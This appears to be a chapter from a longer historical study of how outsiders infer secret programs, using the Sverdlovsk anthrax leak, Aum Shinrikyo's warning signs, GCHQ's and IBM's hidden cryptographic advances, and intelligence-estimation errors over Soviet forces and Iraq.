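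In 1988, at meetings that Meselson arranged in the United States, Soviet physicians blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that they described 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible", and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. The Soviet death toll was nearly right, and much more accurate than Western press reports of a thousand deaths, but the physicians' account of how the victims caught the disease was false.

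### What Pasechnik changed

The Sverdlovsk outbreak was evidence about one site. In 1981 an American interagency group judged there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still had some anthrax for weapons, but called an active program at Sverdlovsk only "possible".

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. He described an enormous organisation developing genetically engineered germs for weapons. He could explain the work's purpose and scale, which a decade of argument about one outbreak had not settled. Wampler and Blanton conclude that earlier American accusations, which many had thought exaggerated, had understated the problem.

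Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik could expose them, and decided to keep lying. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous denial, and the ministry gave way. On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the program. Hoffman takes this as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. If so, a spy who copied Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev would have obtained a misleading document.

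In August the foreign minister's notes for a meeting with his American counterpart still read "We have no biological weapons". British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious, but the Soviet denials continued. Alibek's defection in 1992 gave Western governments a second, more senior insider, so they relied less on Pasechnik's word.

### How field research settled the cause

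Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the American accusations were right, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. He gave few details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee then expressed doubt. But Meselson was finally able to take a team to the city, in June 1992 and again in August 1993.

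Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold and eaten, while a leak would have affected people downwind of a single point. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team identified the victims from other sources: a list of 68 dead people that the government was using to compensate families, notes on 42 autopsies, various hospital lists and the names on gravestones. It also interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where the victims had been before they fell ill.

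The team knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients lived in the strip but worked outside it.

The team narrowed down the date of exposure using five victims who neither lived nor regularly worked in the area. They had attended classes for army reservists at the base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening, so they must have inhaled the spores during the day that week. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport, which the team got from an archive in Colorado, showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest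 of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of reports. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Autopsy slides showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The team also learned of studies from the 1950s showing that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling the spores. A single leak could therefore explain two months of deaths without any contaminated meat. The American agencies had correctly identified the leak but had also blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson had doubted their whole explanation partly because of that error.

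Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times. It was very strong evidence of where the anthrax came from, but it didn't show what Compound 19 was doing with it. He estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times as much, which would point to weapons. Alibek supported the American view and said that the compound was producing anthrax on an industrial scale and that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. When PBS Frontline reported his account, Russia had still not let Western inspectors into the facility.

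### Aum Shinrikyo in plain sight

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. The group had grown out of a yoga school that its leader, Shoko Asahara, founded in 1984, and Tokyo's government had recognised it as a religious corporation in 1989.

Much of what Aum owned was in plain view. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lists companies in New York, Australia and Taiwan, a chain of computer shops, several restaurants and two chemical firms. Aum also bought a 500,000-acre sheep ranch in Western Australia and a Russian military helicopter. American officials paid little attention. One senior law enforcement official told the subcommittee's staff, "They weren't on our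 radar screen."

The Japanese police once came across the weapons program without realising it. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in buying land where the group was building chemical weapons facilities. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, says that Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. He draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study based on interviews with former leaders of the group. The study found that the police pursuit was remarkably lax but that occasional police action had disrupted the weapons work.

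### The warnings and who held them

The table lists the main warnings before the Tokyo attack. The details come mostly from the Senate inquiry; *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004); *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* (Schreiber, 2026); and a review of *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the police investigation.

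| Date | Warning | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| From 1989 | Families accuse Aum of kidnapping and assault. A lawyer acting against it vanishes with his wife and baby, and an Aum badge turns up in their home | Local police, including Kanagawa's |
| 1 July 1993 | Neighbours make 118 complaints about a foul-smelling mist from Aum's building in Kameido, Tokyo | A local environmental health office |
| 27 June 1994 | Sarin kills eight people in the city of Matsumoto. The injured include judges hearing a case against Aum | Nagano police |
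| July 1994 | A strange smell spreads near Aum's compound in Yamanashi, and plants die. Aum refuses to let the police in | Police in Yamanashi |
| By August 1994 | Investigators trace purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum front company | Nagano police |
| About August 1994 | Investigators find a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter from before the Matsumoto attack | Kanagawa police |
| 16 November 1994 | Chemists find sarin residue in soil from near the compound | National Police Agency |
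| 1 January 1995 | The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reports the residue on its front page | Anyone who read the paper |

Most of these warnings could have had an innocent explanation. Bad smells have many causes, and religious groups often quarrel with their members' families. In Matsumoto the police suspected a former chemical salesman who kept chemicals at home, although nothing he had could have produced sarin. Each prefecture had its own police force, and these forces shared little with each other.

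Bayes' rule shows how much this separation could matter. Suppose that, before any warnings, the chance that a particular religious group is making nerve gas is 1 in 10,000, and that there are three independent clues, each 20 times as likely if the group is making gas as if it isn't. An office that knows of only one clue should raise its estimate to about 0.2 percent, and would reasonably turn to other work. An office that knows of all three should multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, to get a probability of about 44 percent. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this, three offices could each judge their own evidence sensibly and all miss the danger.

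Aum also made itself hard to investigate. It filed more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of its recognition as a religious body, and some reporters who looked into it were physically attacked. The police did not expect a religious group to use chemical weapons. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that when he took over the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau in September 1993, "we did not recognize the group as a dangerous organization".

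### Four months of knowing

By mid-November 1994 the National Police Agency had put the main clues together, so poor communication can't explain what happened afterwards. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) reports that nine days after the laboratory reported the residue, Kakimi's bureau had a plan to search Aum's premises with 600 investigators, and that on 15 December senior officials discussed it for an hour and decided a search was premature.

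The police had several reasons for waiting. Officers might die raiding a nerve gas plant, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. The plan relied on two cases in which Aum had confined people against their will, but the police thought they had too little evidence to arrest the suspects. Tokyo's police had the most investigators, but they had no Aum case in their territory and joined only after Aum members abducted a notary office employee there on 28 February. Officials then set the raid for 22 March, though they were still arguing about the arrangements on 19 March.

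Aum attacked the next morning, apparently to disrupt the raid. It could have learned about the plan from its six followers in the Tokyo police, or from a weekly magazine that on 16 March quoted an official as saying that a major raid was coming, probably by early May. The group already knew from the *Yomiuri* story in January what the police had found in the soil.

Some outsiders reached the right conclusion from public evidence. In an article that went on sale in January, Kyle Olson, an American specialist in terrorism, warned that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to poison gas and that the Matsumoto attackers would next strike a larger target. He did not name Aum, but anonymous letters linking the group to Matsumoto had been circulating among journalists since the autumn.

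### How outsiders overrated the group's biology

The authorities had underestimated Aum's chemical weapons before the attack, but outsiders overestimated its biological weapons afterwards. In October 1995, for example, the Senate subcommittee's staff listed anthrax, botulism and Q fever among the biological weapons Aum had produced. Aum had certainly tried to produce such weapons. In 1990 it sprayed what its members believed was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport and Japan's parliament, but nobody seems to have fallen ill or noticed.

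Aum Shinrikyo intended the mist it sprayed at Kameido in 1993 to cause an anthrax epidemic. Officials collected and refrigerated some of the fluid at the time, but nobody tested it for germs until an American laboratory received the one remaining sample in November 1999. Takahashi and colleagues found that it contained an anthrax strain used to vaccinate animals, which is generally harmless to healthy people. They also telephoned 39 clinics and hospital departments serving the area and found no sign that the mist had given anyone anthrax.

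Aum had more than $1 billion and had recruited trained scientists, and outsiders seem to have treated these resources as evidence of success. The Americans who feared a German atomic bomb had made a similar mistake. The sarin attacks made claims about Aum's biological weapons easier to believe, and its leaders exaggerated their own progress. Writers then repeated one another, and *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) calls the result a "serial propagation of misinformation". Danzig's interviews took place years later because Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

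A prompt test of the Kameido fluid would still have been useful. Even a harmless strain of anthrax would have been very hard for a religious group to explain, and the police would have had nearly a year to investigate before the Matsumoto attack.

### A closed city and an unasked question

Accidental releases helped expose both programs, anthrax from Compound 19 and fumes from Aum's compound in Yamanashi. But the Soviet state could keep foreigners out of Sverdlovsk, seize the hospital records and send doctors abroad with a false explanation. More satellite photographs would have done little to overcome this concealment. Western governments needed people from inside the Soviet program, and Meselson's team could not do its fieldwork until the Soviet Union collapsed.

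Aum had no comparable protection. In October 1994 a Nagano detective posed as a hiker picking wild vegetables and collected soil from around the compound. Chemists had identified sarin residue in it by mid-November. The police could have taken the same samples in July, when the neighbours first complained about the smell.

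## Secret mathematical research: the case of cryptography

Secret research on cryptography leaves even fewer traces than secret research on biological weapons. It needs mathematicians and computers but no raw materials or test sites, and an accident can't cause an outbreak of disease. This makes cryptography the closest historical case to AI research. In the early 1970s, a British intelligence agency and a team at IBM each made important discoveries and kept them secret. Both discoveries eventually became public, so we can see what outsiders could have learned beforehand.

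### Encryption without a shared secret

Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. By the 1960s armed forces needed so many keys that managing them was difficult, but it seemed obvious that there was no alternative. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It described a phone line on which the recipient adds noise while the other person speaks, then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, although the two speakers share no secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls realising in bed one night that ordinary coded messages could work similarly if the recipient took part in the encryption. He wrote up a proof in January 1970.

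In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh explains the idea with padlocks. The recipient hands out open padlocks and keeps the only key. Anyone can lock a box with one, but only the recipient can open it. Ellis had proved that a mathematical padlock was possible, but he didn't have a practical one.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers, say 5 and 7, and announces the product, 35. To send the number 3, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 12. The recipient raises 12 to the 11th power and divides by 35, which leaves a remainder of 3. The recipient can calculate the 11 from the two primes, since 11 × 35 is one more than a multiple of both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. An eavesdropper who knows only the product has to find the primes first, and nobody knew a practical way to do that when the primes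 were very large.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, proposed a related scheme in January 1974. He later found a simpler method that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line.

Outsiders soon made the same discoveries independently. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and, that November, Williamson's simpler method. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the system now called RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea and three and a half on the first practical system. Its lead on the simpler method is harder to judge because Williamson's paper is dated August 1976, but Ellis says Williamson thought of it much earlier. GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier 1998) reports that Ellis had died a few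 days before.

### What an outsider could have noticed

When physics journals stopped publishing papers on fission in 1940, the change was noticeable because physicists had been publishing so many. Cryptography had hardly any public research whose disappearance could be noticed. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the American standards agency NIST, says there was little commercial or academic expertise in the subject. According to Communications of the ACM, colleagues warned Diffie and Hellman against working on it because the government dominated the field. An outsider might have learned that GCHQ was hiring mathematicians, but this would not have revealed secret research, since GCHQ needed them for ordinary codes anyway.

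Outsiders also had no product to examine. In December 1977, nearly eight years after his proof, Ellis wrote in an internal paper that the method had only just reached the stage of "being considered for possible applications". The paper is quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

One reason for the delay was that the inventors were not sure the method was secure. Williamson wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he had no proof of its security, and that he needed help from someone who knew more number theory. The journalist Duncan Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, blames this uncertainty on secrecy, because an academic could have consulted the best mathematicians in the world. A spy at GCHQ could therefore have stolen the method but not learned whether it was secure, because nobody there knew.

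A few hints emerged after outsiders had published. In the early 1980s Bobby Inman, a former director of GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), reportedly said that the NSA had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Campbell says nobody has substantiated this, and suspects that Inman had heard an incomplete account of the British work. Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, mentions hearing "spook-types" use Ellis's term, "non-secret encryption". These hints were weak evidence, because anyone can claim to have had an idea first once it is public.

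Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that GCHQ's 1997 release put retyped papers online and that GCHQ would not provide the originals. Diffie nevertheless accepted GCHQ's claim as probably true. The Aperiodical reports that GCHQ published two of Ellis's 1970 papers in 2016.

### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

IBM's secret was different because it shaped a product that anyone could study. In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one, the NSA evaluated it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the full algorithm but not the reasons behind its design.

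DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round it mixes half the data with part of the key, then looks up the result in eight substitution tables. Each table replaces six bits with four. The tables are the only part of DES that simple algebra cannot undo, so a badly chosen table could make the whole cipher insecure. The tables were also the obvious place to hide a weakness that only the NSA knew how to use.

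Critics suspected that the NSA had done this. In 1976 a Stanford group including Diffie and Hellman studied the tables and worked out several of the rules IBM had used to choose them. The tables were plainly not random, but nobody outside could tell whether their structure made DES stronger or weaker. That September the Bureau held a workshop on the mathematics of DES, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke describe in an official report. Some participants objected that they could not assess the cipher properly without knowing all of IBM's design rules.

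According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM replied that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it. The committee's staff concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. As far as anyone now knows, that was correct, but the full study was classified, so critics had to take the conclusion on trust. IBM's answer was evidence that its designers or the NSA knew something outsiders did not. It did not show whether they knew of a hidden weakness or a hidden strength, because the NSA would have wanted equally to keep either one secret.

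### How differences reveal the key

The explanation came in 1990, when Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, published a new way to attack ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits. DES mixes in the key by flipping the data bits wherever the key has a 1. This flips both messages in the same places, so the difference between them stays the same. With ⊕ for this kind of mixing, a and b for the two messages and k for the key:

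(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to a table differ without knowing the inputs. On average, each of the 16 possible output differences should appear one time in 16. But in the first DES table, when the inputs differ by 110100, the outputs differ by 0010 a quarter of the time, and eight of the 16 differences never appear. The attacker looks for a chain of likely differences that runs through most of the cipher. Pairs of messages that follow the chain reveal bits of the key.

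The best chain against DES has about a 1 in 234 chance of holding each time it passes through two rounds. It must hold six times in a row to get through 13 rounds, which happens for about one in 234⁶ ≈ 2⁴⁷ pairs. A designer can therefore make the attack much harder by choosing tables that lower the probability at each step.

In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) tested DES with different tables. The table below uses their basic attack, without later improvements.

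| Substitution tables | Pairs of messages needed to start recovering the key |
|---|---|
| The real ones | 2⁵⁷ |
| Random order within each row | 2⁴³ to 2⁴⁷ |
| The real ones with one entry changed for the worse | 2³⁷ |
| All output differences equally likely | 2³⁰ |
| Completely random | About 2²⁰ |

The real tables made the basic attack slower than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys. Completely random tables would have been very weak. A fairer comparison is with tables that are random except that each row contains every number from 0 to 15 exactly once, a property anyone could see in the real tables. Biham and Shamir estimated that more than 90 percent of such tables are at least a thousand times easier to attack than the real ones, so designers who had only this property in mind would have had less than a one in ten chance of doing as well by luck.

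The designers also could not easily have protected DES by accident while following some other sensible rule. After 1990, several researchers proposed defending DES by making all output differences equally likely, which turned out to make it much weaker. The real tables were therefore strong evidence that somebody had known about the attack in the 1970s.

The number of rounds in DES is weaker evidence than it first looked, because its match with the attack's limit was probably partly luck. In 1990 the attack was faster than trying every key only for versions with up to 15 rounds, and the real cipher has 16. By 1993, however, Biham and Shamir had improved the attack enough to break all 16 rounds with 2⁴⁷ chosen messages. This was still impractical, since the attacker would have to get the target's own machine to encrypt them.

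Shortly before their book went to press, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, told them that his team had known about the attack in 1974 and designed the tables to defeat it. Coppersmith (1994) then published the design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. IBM had called the method the "T attack" and kept it secret after talks with the NSA, because it worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it were published.

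One of IBM's rules was that no input difference could lead to the same output difference more than a quarter of the time. The 110100 example reaches this limit. Checking all eight tables means comparing 8 × 64 × 64 = 32,768 pairs of inputs, which a computer of the 1970s could easily have done. Outsiders had the data they needed to find the rule, but they had not thought to make this comparison.

It is still unclear who deserves credit for the tables. Coppersmith describes them as IBM's work, and the Senate staff said the NSA had assisted only "indirectly". But Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, as saying "We had to change the S-boxes" (the tables).

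### The short key

Critics had better grounds to suspect the key, because they could judge it without secret mathematics. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values. Diffie and Hellman imagined a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every key in about 20 hours, and they estimated it would cost $20 million to build. Most participants at a workshop in August 1976 were less worried, and expected a search to take between six months and ten years once someone had built the equipment.

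The Senate staff reported that most of the scientists they consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years, and that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". According to a passage from the NSA's own history, which the digital library SolarSPELL reproduces, the NSA had tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

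Removing one bit from the key halves the work of trying every key. Diffie and Hellman's machine would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key, but less than five minutes to try every 48-bit key. The most likely explanation is that the NSA wanted to be able to search the keys itself, though this doesn't show that it had built a machine to do so. Strong tables and a short key would have suited the NSA, because only an agency rich enough to try every key could then break the cipher.

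If that was the plan, the advantage did not last. Schneier says in *The Legacy of DES* that by 1998 a $220,000 machine could find a DES key in a few days. The journalist Steven Levy says in *Inkwell* that the key length was the only "hole" in DES, and that the NSA had underestimated how widely people would use the cipher.

### What the tables could not reveal

Outsiders could infer from the tables only the minimum that the designers had known. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack his team had known of, and he refused to say.

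The tables also give some evidence of what the designers did not know. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less encrypted text and does not require the attacker to choose the messages. Coppersmith wrote that a stricter rule for the tables would have made the cipher more resistant to this attack, and that as far as he could remember his team had not used one. Outsiders had probably overtaken IBM's designers by the time of Matsui's work. The NSA is harder to judge, since it could have known about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s without telling IBM.

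IBM's lead lasted about sixteen years, and outsiders could recognise it only once they had caught up. GCHQ's lead was shorter, but it stayed hidden for another two decades after outsiders had caught up, because they had no GCHQ product to examine. The Stanford group probably learned as much from the DES tables as anyone could without the missing idea. In 1976 it could show that the designers were following rules they would not explain, but outsiders took another fourteen years to work out what the rules were for.

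## Why errors repeat: mirror imaging, worst-case incentives and Iraq

The Stanford cryptographers could leave the purpose of the rules behind DES unresolved. Intelligence agencies seldom can, because governments have to decide what to build and whom to deter before the evidence is complete. Analysts therefore fill the gaps with assumptions. The same kinds of error recurred for half a century, which suggests that these assumptions were not just random guesses. The usual explanations are mirror imaging and worst-case estimating.

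### Filling the gap with one's own plans

An analyst may have good photographs of a rival's bomber and still have to guess how many the rival will build. He knows his own government's war plans best, so he works out what his own air force would want in the rival's place. The resulting estimate can be detailed and consistent, and look like research, even though none of it is based on evidence of the rival's plans.

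In 1954, for example, American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, although the Soviet air force had never refuelled a plane in flight. It acquired about 70. American planners cared most about striking another continent, and Garthoff thinks the estimators assumed that Soviet planners did too.

The same assumption also led American estimators to underestimate Soviet forces. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union would want about 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not America. It eventually built 709. The estimators thought of these regions as peripheral, but American bombers and missiles were stationed there, close to Soviet borders. By October 1963 the estimators had seen most of the build-up and still admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale". A summary published by the State Department, apparently of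 the same estimate, attributes the Soviet posture partly to "an apparent lag in military thinking".

### Why an unlikely threat is worth reporting

Worst-case estimating has more to do with blame. Suppose an analyst must either warn of a secret weapons program or say nothing. If he misses a real program, there will be an inquiry and perhaps a war. If he raises a false alarm, some money is wasted and few people remember. Say the first mistake is 20 times as bad for him as the second.

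| | Program exists | No program |
|---|---|---|
| He warns | 0 | 1 |
| He says nothing | 20 | 0 |

If missing a real program is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the probability of a program is p, then saying nothing has an expected loss of 20p and warning has an expected loss of 1 − p. Warning has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses.

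An analyst can reasonably warn of a program when the probability is only 10 percent. But a minister who reads the warning as "they probably have a program" will be wrong nine times out of ten. He may also add a safety margin of his own, without knowing that the analyst has already added one. If the analyst had reported the 10 percent figure instead, the minister could have decided what it justified, which might be paying for another satellite but not starting a war.

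Cautious estimates also become more extreme when they are combined. Suppose one analyst estimates how many missiles a country has, another estimates their accuracy and a third their reliability, and each picks a figure with only a one in ten chance of being exceeded. If the three quantities are independent, the chance that all three figures will be exceeded is one in a thousand. The combined estimate therefore describes a very unlikely force, even though no single figure is extreme.

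American estimators believed that underestimating the Soviet Union could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only bring what Garthoff calls "over insurance". He objects that elected leaders should have decided how much insurance to buy, and that the estimators sometimes decided for them by hedging. The insurance could also frighten the Soviets. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a special alert for a surprise nuclear attack by NATO and maintained it through much of the decade.

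Military services have a further reason to estimate high, since a large threat helps justify their budgets. In January 1960 Khrushchev said the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, while the American estimate was 4,325,000. The CIA's director ordered a new study, and each American service sent in figures for its Soviet counterpart. The total was even higher than the earlier American estimate. When CIA analysts asked for supporting evidence, the services often had none, and in May the agencies accepted Khrushchev's figure as substantially correct.

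This doesn't prove that anyone was inflating the numbers to get money. The Air Force had been counting aircraft and the Navy ships, and both had little evidence about people. But nobody had checked the estimates, because guessing high had not been penalized.

Good news about a threat may also get less publicity than bad news. From 1976, American officials said that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 or 5 percent a year. In 1982 the CIA found that the true rate had been about 2 percent, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The agency quietly told Congress in 1983, and the Secretary of Defense stopped mentioning the subject.

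### What inspectors found in Iraq in 1991

Iraq is a good test of both explanations because the errors there ran in opposite directions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a large secret effort to enrich uranium by the electromagnetic method, which uses a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. Atoms of uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they curve more tightly and land in a different place. The Manhattan Project had used this method, but the United States then gave it up because it needed huge amounts of equipment and electricity.

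Western specialists thought electromagnetic uranium enrichment was obsolete and watched mostly for modern centrifuges. International inspectors uncovered Iraq's electromagnetic program only after Iraq had lost the war. The mistake looks like mirror imaging. A rich country with a free choice would not have picked the old method, but Iraq could not openly buy the best equipment, and much of the old American work had been published.

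Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, says the American agencies were dismayed to learn how much they had underestimated Iraq's weapons work. They missed it partly because Iraq had run an extensive deception program. Over the next few years, Iraqi officials admitted to activities only when inspectors confronted them with proof, and moved records out the back door while inspectors waited at the front.

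### How the first mistake fed the second

After inspectors left Iraq in 1998, American and British intelligence never found an adequate replacement source. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, search teams found no stockpiles or active programs. A presidential commission concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as the Arms Control Association reported. Laurence Silberman, the commission's co-chairman, told reporters that the agencies had relied on assumptions from the 1991 war, according to RFE/RL.

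Jervis calls this overlearning. People who have made a painful mistake take such care not to repeat it that they become more likely to make the opposite one. After 1991 the analysts were unlikely to miss a real Iraqi program but prone to see one in weak evidence.

Analysts knew they weren't seeing a complete weapons program and assumed that Iraq was hiding the rest. According to one CIA memo, "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors showed that the biological weapons plants "are well hidden". When satellite photographs contradicted an informant's story, analysts dismissed the photographs as probable Iraqi deception. Groves's staff had reasoned in much the same way about a German bomb.

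After 1991, analysts had good reason to give little weight to searches that found nothing. But those searches could not be evidence that Iraq had a program, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing when no program exists as when one does.

The intelligence agencies also missed the possibility that Saddam Hussein had changed his policy. In 1995 his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. The public heard instead that he had said the programs were continuing. Jervis cannot explain who spread this version, or why the agencies paid so little attention to what Kamel had actually said.

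### Curveball

The most alarming claims about Iraq's biological weapons came largely from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. He made up a story that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile laboratories. The story sounded right to American specialists because they already believed that such programs tended to move away from large fixed plants.

The Germans limited American access to Curveball, falsely claiming that he disliked Americans and spoke no English. The only American who met him came away sceptical. Most analysts knew him through the Defense Intelligence Agency's summaries of German summaries. The CIA's clandestine service, which had the most practice at spotting fabricators, did not begin checking him until late 2002.

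Some officers in that service apparently thought the analysts could check him by seeing whether his story fitted the other evidence. This was circular, because the analysts believed his story partly because he seemed a good source, and he seemed a good source partly because his story fitted what they believed. His story may have fitted so well because he had looked up the subject on the internet.

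His reports also affected estimates of other weapons, leading chemical weapons analysts to raise their figures and become more confident in them. Jervis thinks this kind of inference can be reasonable, because a ruler making one forbidden weapon is more likely to be making others. But it meant one liar could distort several estimates, which then seemed to support one another.

### The plausible answer was wrong

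Jervis doubts that political pressure was the main cause of the 2002 estimate, though many people blame it because the Bush administration wanted a case for war. The same administration pushed hard for evidence that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, and the agencies kept saying they had no good evidence of a partnership. Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also believed Iraq had the weapons. This counts against American pressure as the cause, but it is weaker evidence that the belief was reasonable, because these services knew the same history and shared some sources.

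Jervis thinks the analysts believed in the programs mainly because they were plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had the money and the scientists, and was obstructing inspectors even though this did his country great harm. This background made each new report look convincing. For example, Iraq had bought its aluminium tubes through front companies, and analysts took the secrecy as a sign that the tubes were for enriching uranium. The tubes were actually for ordinary rockets, but sanctions banned Iraq from importing them for that purpose too, so it would have bought them secretly in either case.

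The tubes' very precise specifications also looked suspicious. The engineers were in fact using them to make up for other faults in the rocket, which they could not fix directly without quarrelling with the project's head, a crony of Saddam's.

The true explanation for Saddam's behavior would have sounded absurd in 2002. He had given up his active programs but wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he still had weapons. He feared that inspectors would help the Americans find and kill him. By late 2002 he had convinced himself that the United States would not invade. Analysts assumed that a ruler with nothing to hide would prove it to save himself, as they would have done, so mirror imaging played some part here too.

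Jervis concludes that even good analysts would have judged that Iraq probably had active programs. But he argues that the actual analysts should have been much less certain, and should have told readers how much they were relying on Saddam's past behaviour. He compares their evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal conviction.

This seems fair for October 2002, but less so for March 2003. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They found nothing at a supposedly important biological weapons site, and they saw the aluminium tubes in use as rocket parts. They had followed up only about half of the British leads, so their failure to find weapons was not conclusive, but it should have lowered everyone's confidence. The agencies did not reassess their judgments, which Jervis considers perhaps the best evidence of political influence. He suspects that by then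 people saw that war was coming and stopped looking closely at the evidence.

Worst-case estimating also had some influence, at least in Britain. The Butler Review warned of "worst-case estimates, shorn of their caveats, becoming the 'prevailing wisdom'", in a passage quoted by The Independent. After the attacks of September 2001, missing a threat would also have seemed more dangerous than before, so even a less likely threat would have seemed worth a warning. That could explain why agencies warned about Iraq, but not why they sounded so sure.

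### The decade of low estimates

Forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s suggest that agencies did not always lean towards the worst case. In 1974 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that secretaries of defense had given Congress during that decade with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. His finding challenged the common belief that agencies had overestimated Soviet missiles throughout the Cold War.

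The National Intelligence Estimates that Garthoff reviews show the same thing for intercontinental missiles.

| Estimate | Forecast of launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

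Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, publishes Soviet records with somewhat lower totals, such as 1,254 for 1970 and 1,416 for 1976. These totals are above the forecasts for those years even though they leave out the oldest missiles.

The Air Force had as much reason as ever to want a high estimate of the Soviet threat, but in 1964 it forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet launchers for 1970. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that budgets drive estimates. The analysts seem to have lacked a good way to judge how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says they struggled for most of the decade to find criteria.

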